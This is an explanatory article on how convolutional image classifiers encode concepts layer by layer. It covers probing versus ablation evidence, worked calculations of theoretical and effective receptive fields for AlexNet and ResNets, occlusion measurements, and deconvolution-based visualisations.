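# How convolutional networks encode concepts across their layers, and how the receptive field limits them

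## What does it mean for a layer to encode a concept?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes small filters over its input, usually an image. An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class it knows, such as "airliner" or "ski resort". It computes the scores through a stack of layers, each of which calculates its values from those of the layer below. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the scores are right. Nobody specifies what each layer should detect, so whatever the layers detect is a by-product of this training.

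Researchers have been examining trained networks for such by-products since about 2013. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that the early work found a progression from simple visual features to more complex patterns across the layers, and single filters that detect objects and other things people can name. One explanation for the progression is that an early filter covers only a few pixels at a time and can hardly detect more than an edge or a colour, while a late one covers a large part of the image, enough for a wheel or a whole car. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the parts of such a network do, and what researchers have measured when they report that a layer "encodes" something.

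### From pixels to class scores

A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, for example 3 pixels high and 3 wide, with nine weights for each of a pixel's three colour values. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the value under it and adds up the products and a constant. The result is a single number, which is high where the pixels resemble the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeats the calculation with the same weights. With a stride of 1 the filter stops at every pixel, while a stride of 2 makes it stop at every other one and halves the height and width of the grid of results. A learned filter applied across the image in this way is called a unit (the literature also uses "channel", "neuron" or plain "filter"), and its grid of responses is its feature map.

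A nonlinearity follows, usually one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, two convolutions in a row would amount to one larger convolution. Many networks also put pooling steps between the convolutions. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small window, often 2 by 2. The next layer takes these feature maps as input, as the first layer took the colours, so its units can respond to combinations of the patterns detected in the layer below. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. The last of them has 512 units, and the four pooling steps before it reduce the grid from the usual 224 by 224 positions to 14 by 14.

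Older networks pass the last feature maps to fully connected layers, in which every value feeds every output. Many later ones use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. The final class layer then computes a weighted sum of these means for every class. If $a_k(p)$ is the response of unit $k$ at position $p$, and the map has $P$ positions, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_k(p)$$

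with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ from training. The mean keeps how strongly a unit responded and drops where. That loss can be cheap. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, put global average pooling into an older network in place of its fully connected layers, tripled the number of units in the last convolutional layer, and lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

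The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can affect its response. In the first layer it is the size of the filter, and it grows with every further layer. If the first two layers both use 3×3 filters with stride 1, a unit in the second layer takes a 3×3 patch of the first layer's feature map as input. Each number in that patch is computed from a 3×3 window of pixels, and these overlapping windows together cover 5×5 pixels.

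The term "receptive field" comes from neuroscience, where it usually refers to the region of stimulus space that makes a neuron fire, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) explains. This usage covers both the location a neuron is sensitive to and the pattern it prefers, and the same paper describes the receptive fields of convolutional units as growing larger and more complex with depth. The geometric explanation has to separate location from pattern. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) points out that the network's structure alone determines which pixels can affect a unit. The pattern in those pixels that excites the unit depends on training.

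### Concepts, networks and datasets

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name in an image. Zhou and colleagues sorted concepts into six categories when they built Broden, a collection of densely labeled images for testing what units respond to.

| Category | Example | Classes in Broden |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | black | 11 |
| Texture | chequered | 47 |
| Material | wood | 32 |
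| Object part | wheel | 234 |
| Object | airplane | 584 |
| Scene | ski resort | 468 |

A pixel can have labels from several categories. One on the left front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit that responds there could be detecting any of them, and we can only tell which by comparing its responses over many images. Labels for textures and scenes cover whole images, while most others follow outlines within the image. A unit that detects a sensible concept for which Broden has no label gets a low score.

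Much of what researchers know about concepts and layers comes from four networks, all old by the standards of 2026. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. VGG16 (2014), which Bau and colleagues studied, has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters. InceptionV1 (2014), better known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. ResNet-50 (2015) has 50 layers and adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

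Most of the training images come from two collections, ImageNet and Places. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects. Places contains images of scenes. One edition has 2.4 million images in 205 classes, and another has 1.6 million in 365 classes. Two other datasets label parts. PASCAL-Part, one of the sources of Broden, outlines the parts of 20 kinds of object. CUB-200-2011 has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with the positions of body parts and attributes such as bill shape.

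### What "encode" can mean

A researcher who reports that a layer encodes wheels may have found a single unit whose feature map is high on wheels and low elsewhere. She may instead have trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of all the layer's values, and found that it can tell images with wheels from images without. Or she may have established that the network uses the information, by showing that it gets worse at recognising cars when the information is removed from the layer. These are claims about response, readability and use, and one can be true when another is false.

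In a looser sense, a layer encodes a concept if it contains information about the concept in any form. This sense is of little help in comparing layers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that a network never adds information as it passes an image forward, so whatever a late layer contains about wheels was already in the pixels. However, that information can become easier for a simple classifier to extract with depth.

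A unit can respond to a concept without making it readable. In GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. A high value from this unit doesn't show which of the two is in the picture, and it takes a separate test to find out whether the rest of the layer can distinguish them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat such mixed responses as a general obstacle to reading networks one unit at a time. Other units are much more selective. In a VGG16 network trained only on scene labels, Bau and colleagues found a unit that locates airplanes. A threshold on its highest response was enough to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear classifier can read the concept from such a unit by putting all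 its weight on it.

A concept can be readable from a layer without such a unit. Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation $Q$, so that each new value was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on Places, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. So a count of matching units measures how well concepts line up with individual units, and a layer with a low count may hold as much usable information as one with a high count.

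For explanations, the most important distinction is between the information that can be read from a layer and the information the network uses. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested networks on images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A linear classifier on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape correctly for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6%, where chance is 6.25%. AlexNet's own output matched the shape for 19.3% and the texture for 32.1%. In ResNet-50, the classifier identified the shape for 66.2% of the images from the layer just before the final pooling, while the network's output matched it for 16.3%. Part of the difference arises because the linear classifiers were trained on images of this kind and the networks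 were not. But the classifiers also identified shape less accurately from AlexNet's fully connected layers than from its convolutional ones, which suggests that the network discards some shape information before its output.

Untrained networks make a starker case. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a classifier can read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, and shape and texture well above chance. Such a network has learned nothing and has no use for colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions a further way for readable information to sit idle, as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer picks up. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the gap formally. A readout can recover a property $M$ from a layer while the classifier's output $f$ stays the same whatever value an experimenter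 gives to $M$:

$$P(f \mid do(M=m_1)) = P(f \mid do(M=m_2)) \quad \text{for all } m_1, m_2$$

Evidence that a network uses a concept therefore has to come from intervention, and Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a readable concept as only a hypothesis until someone has intervened. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units in VGG16's last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining the network. For the class "ski resort", the four units whose removal reduced accuracy most detect snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing those four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they kept only those twenty and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

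*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had earlier suggested the opposite, after comparing how strongly a unit prefers one class with the harm done by removing it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, meaning that removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replies that most units contribute to only some of the classes, so a loss confined to a few classes barely changes the average over all of them. The ski resort figures support this, since removing the twenty units that ruined accuracy on that class lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. A selective unit can therefore seem unimportant or essential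 depending on whether one measures accuracy over all classes or on a single class, and its selectivity alone predicts neither result. Hu and colleagues also caution that an intervention can show that behaviour depends on a component without showing what the component computes.

### What the receptive field might explain

Receptive fields grow with depth as a matter of arithmetic, and units' responses change as they grow. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reports that in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, deeper units have larger receptive fields and are excited by image regions that are more meaningful to a human viewer. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) finds that patterns of activity across many units similarly correspond to larger parts of objects at higher pooling levels.

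Other things increase with depth besides the receptive field. A unit in the tenth layer comes after nine rounds of filtering and nonlinearity, so it can compute more complicated functions of the pixels in its receptive field. It is also closer to the class layer, where the training labels enter. In an ordinary network these all increase together, so a chart of concepts by layer cannot separate their effects.

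A wide receptive field is not enough for a unit to encode a concept. An untrained network has the same theoretical receptive fields as a trained one. But when Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, searched 35 models for units selective for categories such as faces, bodies and scenes, they found robust ones in every pretrained model and in none of the untrained ones. The training task also matters. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks. Those trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors in the last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors. A version trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors.

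The receptive field limits what a unit can encode. A unit with a receptive field 20 pixels wide cannot detect a whole car that spans 150 pixels, though it may respond to a patch of tyre tread. Receptive fields grow across layers, but the change from textures to parts to objects could also come from the extra computation and the influence of the labels. To measure how much each contributes, researchers need networks in which these causes vary separately, such as a deep network whose last units still have small receptive fields. They also need a realistic estimate of receptive field size, because the size calculated from the architecture is too large. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* reports that measured receptive fields are much smaller than their theoretical size, especially in the later layers.

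## How much of the image can a unit see?

The theoretical receptive field of a unit depends only on the architecture, so calculating it doesn't require training or running the network. It is an upper bound because it includes every pixel that can affect the unit, however weakly. Pixels near the centre usually have far more effect than pixels near the edge, and the effective receptive field is the central region whose pixels have a marked effect. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, the theoretical field is 195 pixels wide, while the measured effective field is about 72.

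### Calculating the theoretical field

The calculation needs two numbers for each layer $l$. One is $r_l$, the width in pixels of the receptive field of its units. The other is the jump $j_l$, the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions of its feature maps. For the image itself, both are 1. A layer with filters $k_l$ wide and a stride of $s_l$ then has

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

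The first equation holds because a filter of width $k_l$ covers $k_l$ neighbouring positions in the layer below. The first position covers $r_{l-1}$ pixels, and each of the others lies one jump further along and adds $j_{l-1}$ new pixels. The second equation holds because one step in the new layer equals $s_l$ steps in the layer below. Pooling windows count as filters. A nonlinearity works on one position at a time, so it has a width of 1 and adds nothing to the receptive field. The same equations apply to height.

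AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so its field is 11 pixels and its jump is 4. The pooling step after it has windows 3 positions wide and a stride of 2. The second and third positions each add 4 pixels, so the field grows to 19, and the stride doubles the jump to 8. The values for the other layers are calculated the same way. "Conv" stands for a convolutional layer and "pool" for the pooling step after it.

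| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Field (pixels) | Jump (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 163 + 2 × 16 = 195 | 32 |

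The small filters of conv3 add 32 pixels to the field, three times the full width of the large filters in conv1, because the jump has grown to 16 by then. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the recurrence and get a single formula for a network of $L$ layers:

$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each stride multiplies the number of pixels that every later layer adds to the receptive field. Thirteen layers of 3×3 filters with a stride of 1 would have a field 27 pixels wide. VGG16 also has thirteen such layers, but its five pooling steps, each with a stride of 2, widen the field to 212 pixels.

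That figure applies after the fifth pooling step. VGG16's last convolutional layer, where Bau and colleagues found their airplane unit, has a receptive field of 196 pixels. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 163 pixels, and the 195 usually listed for the network applies to the pooling step after it. Published sizes can therefore differ just because one author measures one step later than another. In the fully connected layers, and after global average pooling, every value depends on the whole image.

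### Networks with several paths

ResNet-50 starts with a filter 7 pixels wide and a pooling window 3 positions wide, both with a stride of 2. Together they give a field of 11 pixels and a jump of 4. Four stages of blocks follow. Each block has a 3×3 filter between two 1×1 filters, and only the 3×3 filter enlarges the field. The grid of positions halves between stages, and the size of the field depends on exactly where this happens.

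| Stage | 3×3 filters | Field if the first 3×3 filter has the stride | Field if the stride comes before it | Jump within the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 267 | 291 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 427 | 483 | 32 |

If the first 3×3 filter of a stage does the halving, its inputs are still spaced at the old, smaller jump. If an earlier layer does the halving, the filter's inputs are spaced at the doubled jump, so it widens the field by twice as much. Halving earlier makes the field 8 pixels wider at the end of the second stage and 56 wider at the end of the fourth. Both versions are widely used under the same name. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for a ResNet-50 from a TensorFlow library, and *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) lists 427 for the one in torchvision, PyTorch's standard collection of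 vision models.

The number of layers is a poor guide to the size of the field. ResNet-34 has fewer layers than ResNet-50 but a larger field, 899 pixels. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger field to strides early in ResNet-34's blocks. By the recurrence, these strides account for only 56 pixels of the difference. The rest comes from the second 3×3 filter in each of ResNet-34's blocks, where ResNet-50 has 1×1 filters.

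A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so information can also bypass the block. A path that bypasses every block passes through only the first filter and the first pooling window, so it connects a unit in the last stage to a patch just 11 pixels wide. Other paths bypass only some of the blocks. The theoretical field is that of the widest path, here 427 pixels, although much of the information that reaches the unit may arrive by narrower paths. GoogLeNet also has parallel paths, but it places their outputs side by side as separate units. A unit behind a 1×1 filter therefore has a smaller field than a unit behind a 5×5 filter in the same layer, and a single figure for that layer gives only the largest field.

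Parallel paths also need to line up. According to Araujo and colleagues, this requires all paths to have the same total stride and their windows to have the same centre. In their example of a small network that breaks both conditions, one path has a total stride of 2 and the other 1, so the two windows shift relative to each other from one position to the next. One output depends on six input values and its neighbour on five, so no single field size holds at every position.

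### Padding and image borders

Near the edge of an image, part of a unit's receptive field lies outside it. Networks usually surround each feature map with a margin of zeros, called padding, so that filters can also be centred on the outermost positions. Padding does not change the size of the field, but it does change where the field lies. According to Araujo and colleagues, the leftmost pixel in the field of position $i$, counting from 0, is

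$$u_i = i\,S - P$$

where $S$ is the layer's jump and $P$ is the padding of all layers so far, converted to input pixels. AlexNet pads the input of conv2 by two positions on each side, at a jump of 8, and the inputs of conv3, conv4 and conv5 by one position each, at a jump of 16. At pool5 this makes $P = 2 \times 8 + 3 \times 16 = 64$.

The first position of pool5 therefore covers pixels −64 to 130, and a third of that width lies outside the image. In the common version of AlexNet, which takes images 227 pixels wide and has a 6 by 6 pool5 grid, only the central 4 of the 36 positions have fields entirely inside the image. In a corner, the nominal field of 195 by 195 pixels contains only 131 by 131 pixels of image, or 45% of its area, so the same unit receives less of the image there than at the center.

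### Why central pixels count more

The calculation so far treats a pixel as either inside the field or outside. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) measured how much each pixel inside the field matters. They used the derivative $\partial y / \partial x_{i,j}$, which is how much the unit's response $y$ changes when pixel $x_{i,j}$ changes slightly, relative to the size of that change. It is easy to compute with backpropagation, the procedure that traces errors back through the layers during training. One sets the derivative to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at all others in the layer, then propagates these values back to the image.

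The simplest case is a stack of layers with a stride of 1, no nonlinearities and filters whose weights are all equal. In one dimension, with filters 3 positions wide, a pixel's influence can move one position left, stay in place or move one position right at each layer. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to the pixel is then proportional to the number of paths between them. With two layers, the central pixel has three paths, the pixels next to it have two each, and the outermost pixels have one each. With 20 layers, the central pixel has about 377 million paths, while an outermost pixel still has only one, because its influence has to move in the same direction at every layer.

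Dividing these counts by the total number of paths gives the probability distribution of a sum of $n$ random steps, where each step is equally likely to take any of the $k$ positions in the filter. A single step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add up. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such steps approaches a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation is

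$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Luo and colleagues use this $\sigma$ as the size of the effective receptive field, roughly its radius. For 20 layers of uniform 3×3 filters, $\sigma$ is about 3.7 pixels, while the theoretical field is 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels wide. Along each axis, the central 15 pixels carry about 96% of the influence, so the central 15×15 square carries about 92% of the total in 13% of the field's area. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide, almost four times as large, but $\sigma$ only doubles to 7.3. The theoretical field grows linearly with depth while the effective field grows with the square root of depth, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of the theoretical one in deeper networks.

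Real filters have unequal weights, many of them negative. For random weights with a mean of zero, the derivative is zero on average, so Luo and colleagues tracked its variance, which spreads from layer to layer by the same rule. To handle nonlinearities, they also assumed that which units are switched off is independent of the weights. In their tests on artificial networks with random weights, the effective field grew as depth to the power of 0.56, compared with the predicted 0.5. Its share of the theoretical field shrank as depth to the power of −0.43, compared with the predicted −0.5.

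Unequal weights can widen the field, but 20 layers of non-negative 3×3 filters reach a $\sigma$ of only 4.5 pixels even when each filter puts all its weight on its outermost positions, which maximizes the variance. Luo and colleagues tried a milder version, starting training with larger weights towards the edges of the filters. In a few runs this made training about 30% faster, but the benefit was not consistent.

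Donier (2019), in *Capacity allocation through neural network layers*, derived the same square-root law in a different way. He tracked how a network distributes its modelling capacity (roughly its number of independent parameters) over the input, and found that this capacity spreads backwards through the layers like heat through a metal bar. He notes that his assumptions closely resemble those of Luo and colleagues, so his result is a second derivation, not a test on real networks.

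### Strides, dilation and skip connections

Strides lengthen the steps in later layers. A step in layer $l$ covers $j_{l-1}$ pixels, so the layer adds $j_{l-1}^2(k_l^2-1)/12$ to the variance. In AlexNet, conv3 adds 171 square pixels and conv1 only 10, even though conv3 has much smaller filters. If all weights were equal and the pooling steps took averages, $\sigma$ at pool5 would be about 30 pixels. Subsampling therefore widens the effective field as well as the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing 3 of the 15 layers in a stack with stride-2 layers.

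Dilation has a similar effect. A dilated filter leaves gaps between the positions it samples, so it spans a larger area with the same number of weights. With a dilation factor of $\alpha$, the filter width in the recurrence becomes $\alpha(k-1)+1$. Luo and colleagues gave three of the 15 layers dilation factors of 2, 4 and 8. The effective field widened considerably and became rectangular.

Skip connections make the effective field smaller. Influence that skips a block does not spread there, so a path through a residual network takes fewer steps than there are layers. Donier's analysis is consistent with this. In an ordinary stack of uniform filters, any single path carries a vanishing share of the total influence, but if each layer changes its input only slightly, the path straight down through all the layers keeps a substantial share.

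The order of the operations also affects the effective receptive field. *Effective Receptive Field Ordering Matters for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) compares networks that have the same operations and parameters and differ only in the order in which they expand the receptive field. It finds markedly different effective fields. The square-root formula is therefore a rough guide to a real network, and getting a precise figure requires measuring the field.

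### Effective fields of trained networks

Training tends to widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label every pixel in street scenes from the CamVid dataset. The theoretical field of its top layer was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after it. They also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, yet the effective field did not fill the image even after training had widened it. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studies models that predict functions from a few sample points, and similarly reports that the architecture sets the effective field before training and that the field then adapts to the task.

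Kim and colleagues measured residual networks that others had trained on ImageNet. For each bird photograph in the test set of CUB-200-2011, they averaged all units at the central position of the last feature maps and computed the derivative of that average with respect to every pixel. They set negative derivatives to zero, averaged the resulting maps over the photographs and fitted a Gaussian to the averaged map.

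| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Fitted $\sigma$, horizontal / vertical (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 / 74 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 / 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 / 62 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 / 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 1451 | 61 / 59 |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical field more than triples, but the effective field does not grow. Kim and colleagues point out that this disagrees with the square-root law. The lack of growth is more likely due to influence bypassing the extra blocks than to the edge of the 224-pixel-wide image, since ResNet-34 reaches a much larger $\sigma$ on images of the same size.

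A $\sigma$ of about 63 pixels is small relative to the theoretical field of 427 pixels, but not relative to the image. On the fitted curve for ResNet-50, a pixel at the middle of the image's edge, 112 pixels from the centre, has about a fifth of the central pixel's influence. The middle of the image therefore has the most influence on the central units in a ResNet's last stage, but the rest also affects them. Kim and colleagues averaged over all units in the layer, so their figures do not show how much individual units differ.

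The effective field does grow across the stages of one network. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports $\sigma$ for each stage of ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. On average, $\sigma$ grew by a factor of 2.29 per stage. The theoretical field grows about as fast, from 35 to 427 pixels over the same three transitions, or 2.3 times per stage. The jump doubles from each stage to the next, whereas ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 only add blocks within the stages. In residual networks, the number of times the resolution is halved therefore predicts the effective field better than the number of layers does.

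Kim and colleagues also found that the Gaussian is only an approximation. In the networks they examined, a fine checkerboard of strong and weak pixels lay over it. This pattern arises when a filter of odd width has a stride of 2. When a 3-pixel filter moves two pixels at a time, its windows overlap on every second pixel, so those pixels contribute twice and the others once. Extending the filters to even widths removed the pattern but made classification slightly worse, so a better network would not necessarily avoid the weak pixels.

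Networks with larger receptive fields are not reliably more accurate. Araujo and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy rose with the logarithm of the theoretical receptive field across a range of networks, and conjectured that a large field is necessary for recognition but not sufficient. Among the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, Wide-ResNet-50-2, with a field of 427 pixels, was as accurate as ResNet-152, with a field of 1451 pixels.

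### Networks with large filters

In the formula for $\sigma$, the size of the effective field grows roughly in proportion to the filter width but only with the square root of the number of layers. A few large filters therefore widen it much more than many small ones. Fifteen layers of 3×3 filters have the same 31-pixel theoretical field as one layer of 31×31 filters, but it would take 120 layers of 3×3 filters to match that layer's $\sigma$ of 8.9 pixels.

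Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a network on this principle, RepLKNet, with filters up to 31 positions wide. To limit computation, each large filter works on a single feature map, and 1×1 filters combine the maps. In ResNet-101, 99% of the influence on a central unit comes from less than a quarter of the input area, while in the version of RepLKNet with the largest filters it comes from nearly the whole area. Going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 enlarged the effective field much less. Enlarging RepLKNet's filters from 3×3 to sizes between 13 and 31 raised accuracy on ImageNet by about one percentage point. On ADE20K, where the network labels every pixel of a scene, the score rose by about three points, which suggests that wide context matters more in that task than in classification.

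Later networks used even wider filters, but the extra width did not always improve accuracy. *PeLK* (2024) describes networks with filters up to 151 positions wide. On images 224 pixels wide, the versions with filters up to 51 and 101 positions wide both had 81.6% accuracy, and the version with filters up to 151 had 81.2%. On images 384 pixels wide, the version with filters up to 101 did best.

Large filters also change the shape of the field. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) averaged effective fields over 1,000 images and found that ResNet-101 has a small field that fades smoothly from the centre. Two large-filter networks, SLaK and UniRepLKNet, had much wider fields that did not fade smoothly, so some pixels far from the centre could matter as much as nearer ones. Wang and Xi argue that the smooth shape matters more than extra width. In one version of their own network, combining filters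 7, 9 and 11 positions wide gave 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.8% with filters 27, 29 and 31 wide. That comparison covers only one design, in which other components also shape the field. Still, the results mean that the rule "a unit responds mainly to the centre of its field" is a finding about networks with small filters and should be checked again for others.

### Measuring the field by covering parts of the image

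Derivatives measure how tiny changes to a pixel affect a unit's response. Another way to find the region a unit depends on is to cover part of the image and see whether the response changes. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* did this with two copies of AlexNet, one trained on Places and one on ImageNet, before Luo and colleagues worked out their theory.

The researchers selected the photographs that excited a given unit most from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph and covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, placing the spots on a grid with 3-pixel spacing. They ran all the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's response differed from its response to the intact photograph. This produced a map for each photograph, with higher values where covering the image changed the response more. Finally,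 they shifted the maps to center the position of the unit's strongest response, and averaged them.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, trained on Places | Measured, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

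In pool1, the measured field is nearly as large as the theoretical one. In pool5, it has 37% of the theoretical width and about 14% of the area. Average field sizes hardly differ between the two networks, although one learned to recognise scenes and the other mostly objects, so the architecture seems to determine the average size much more than the training images do. Field size also varies between individual units, and it varies more in deeper layers.

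These widths depend on how large a change in the response counts as important, so they are not directly comparable with the $\sigma$ that Kim and colleagues report. The method can also miss parts of the image that matter. If a unit responds to either of two headlights, covering one may change the response little, and neither will seem important. The measurement uses only the photographs that excite a unit most, so it describes the unit when it is responding strongly. This is an advantage for studying concepts, because those are the responses that researchers try to name.

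### Where an 80-pixel wheel fits

Suppose a photograph shows a car with a wheel 80 pixels across. According to the theoretical sizes, the wheel is too large for the receptive fields in AlexNet's pool2, which are 67 pixels wide, and first fits in conv3, where they are 99 pixels wide. A conv3 field has 19 pixels to spare and the positions are only 16 pixels apart, so at least one field contains the whole wheel, as long as the wheel isn't close to the image border.

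The average unit has a measured receptive field 52 pixels wide in conv3, 60 in conv4 and 72 in pool5. The wheel is too large for the average unit in every layer before the fully connected ones, but some units have wider fields. If the sizes within a layer roughly follow a normal distribution, about a third of the units in pool5 have a measured field at least 80 pixels wide, compared with about 7% in conv4 and less than 1% in conv3.

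A conv3 unit can still respond to wheels, since a hub with spokes or an arc of tyre fits easily into 52 pixels. But it would respond in much the same way to a hub without a tyre, because the pixels covering the rest of the wheel have little effect on the unit.

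## What do visualisations show at each depth?

A unit's receptive field can be large enough to contain a wheel without the unit responding to wheels. To see what a unit responds to, researchers have collected the photographs that produce its highest responses, traced its responses back to the pixels behind them, or generated images that maximise its response. With depth, the resulting pictures change from edges and colours to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. In experiments, however, the pictures barely helped people predict which region of a photograph a unit depends on, and researchers have built networks whose pictures are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

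### Photographs that excite a unit

The simplest way to visualise a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that produce the highest values in the unit's feature map. Each value's position in the map determines its receptive field, so one can crop the photograph to that patch. In AlexNet, the patches grow from 11 pixels wide in conv1 to 163 in conv5. A patch doesn't show which of its contents caused the response. If the patches with the highest values for a conv5 unit all contain cars, the unit may be responding to wheels, windscreens or asphalt.

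*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* also ranked photographs by a layer's total response, using about equal numbers of object images from ImageNet and scene images. In pool2, 55 of the top 100 photographs came from ImageNet for the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and 47 for the AlexNet trained on Places. In fc7, the second fully connected layer, the numbers were 78 and 24. Both networks have the same theoretical receptive fields in every layer, so the growing difference must come from training.

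### Tracing a response back to the pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) investigated which structures within a patch excite a unit. They trained a network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet and attached a deconvolutional network, which runs the same operations in reverse. To examine one response, they set all other values in its layer to zero and worked back to the image by repeating three steps.

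The first step reverses max pooling. Pooling discards the position of the largest value in each window, so the network records that position during the forward pass in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. If a 2×2 window contained the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, with the 5 at the top right, the reconstructed value goes to the top right and the other three positions get zeros. The second step replaces negative values with zero, because the original feature maps contain no negative values. The third step applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the positions that the filter took as input.

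Backpropagation uses the same switches and flipped filters as the deconvolutional network, but at the nonlinearity it blocks a value if the original input there was negative, while the deconvolutional network blocks a value that is itself negative. The deconvolutional network's picture is blank outside the theoretical receptive field, just as the derivatives that Luo and colleagues used to measure effective fields are zero there. Inside the field, the picture resembles a piece of the photograph in which structures are stronger the more they contributed to the response.

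For each unit, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest responses next to the original patches. The patches of one unit in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to grass in the background. To check the reconstructions, they moved a grey square across some photographs, and the response fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the reconstruction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to lettering on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A reconstruction from the strongest feature map can therefore leave out the part of the image on which the classification depends.

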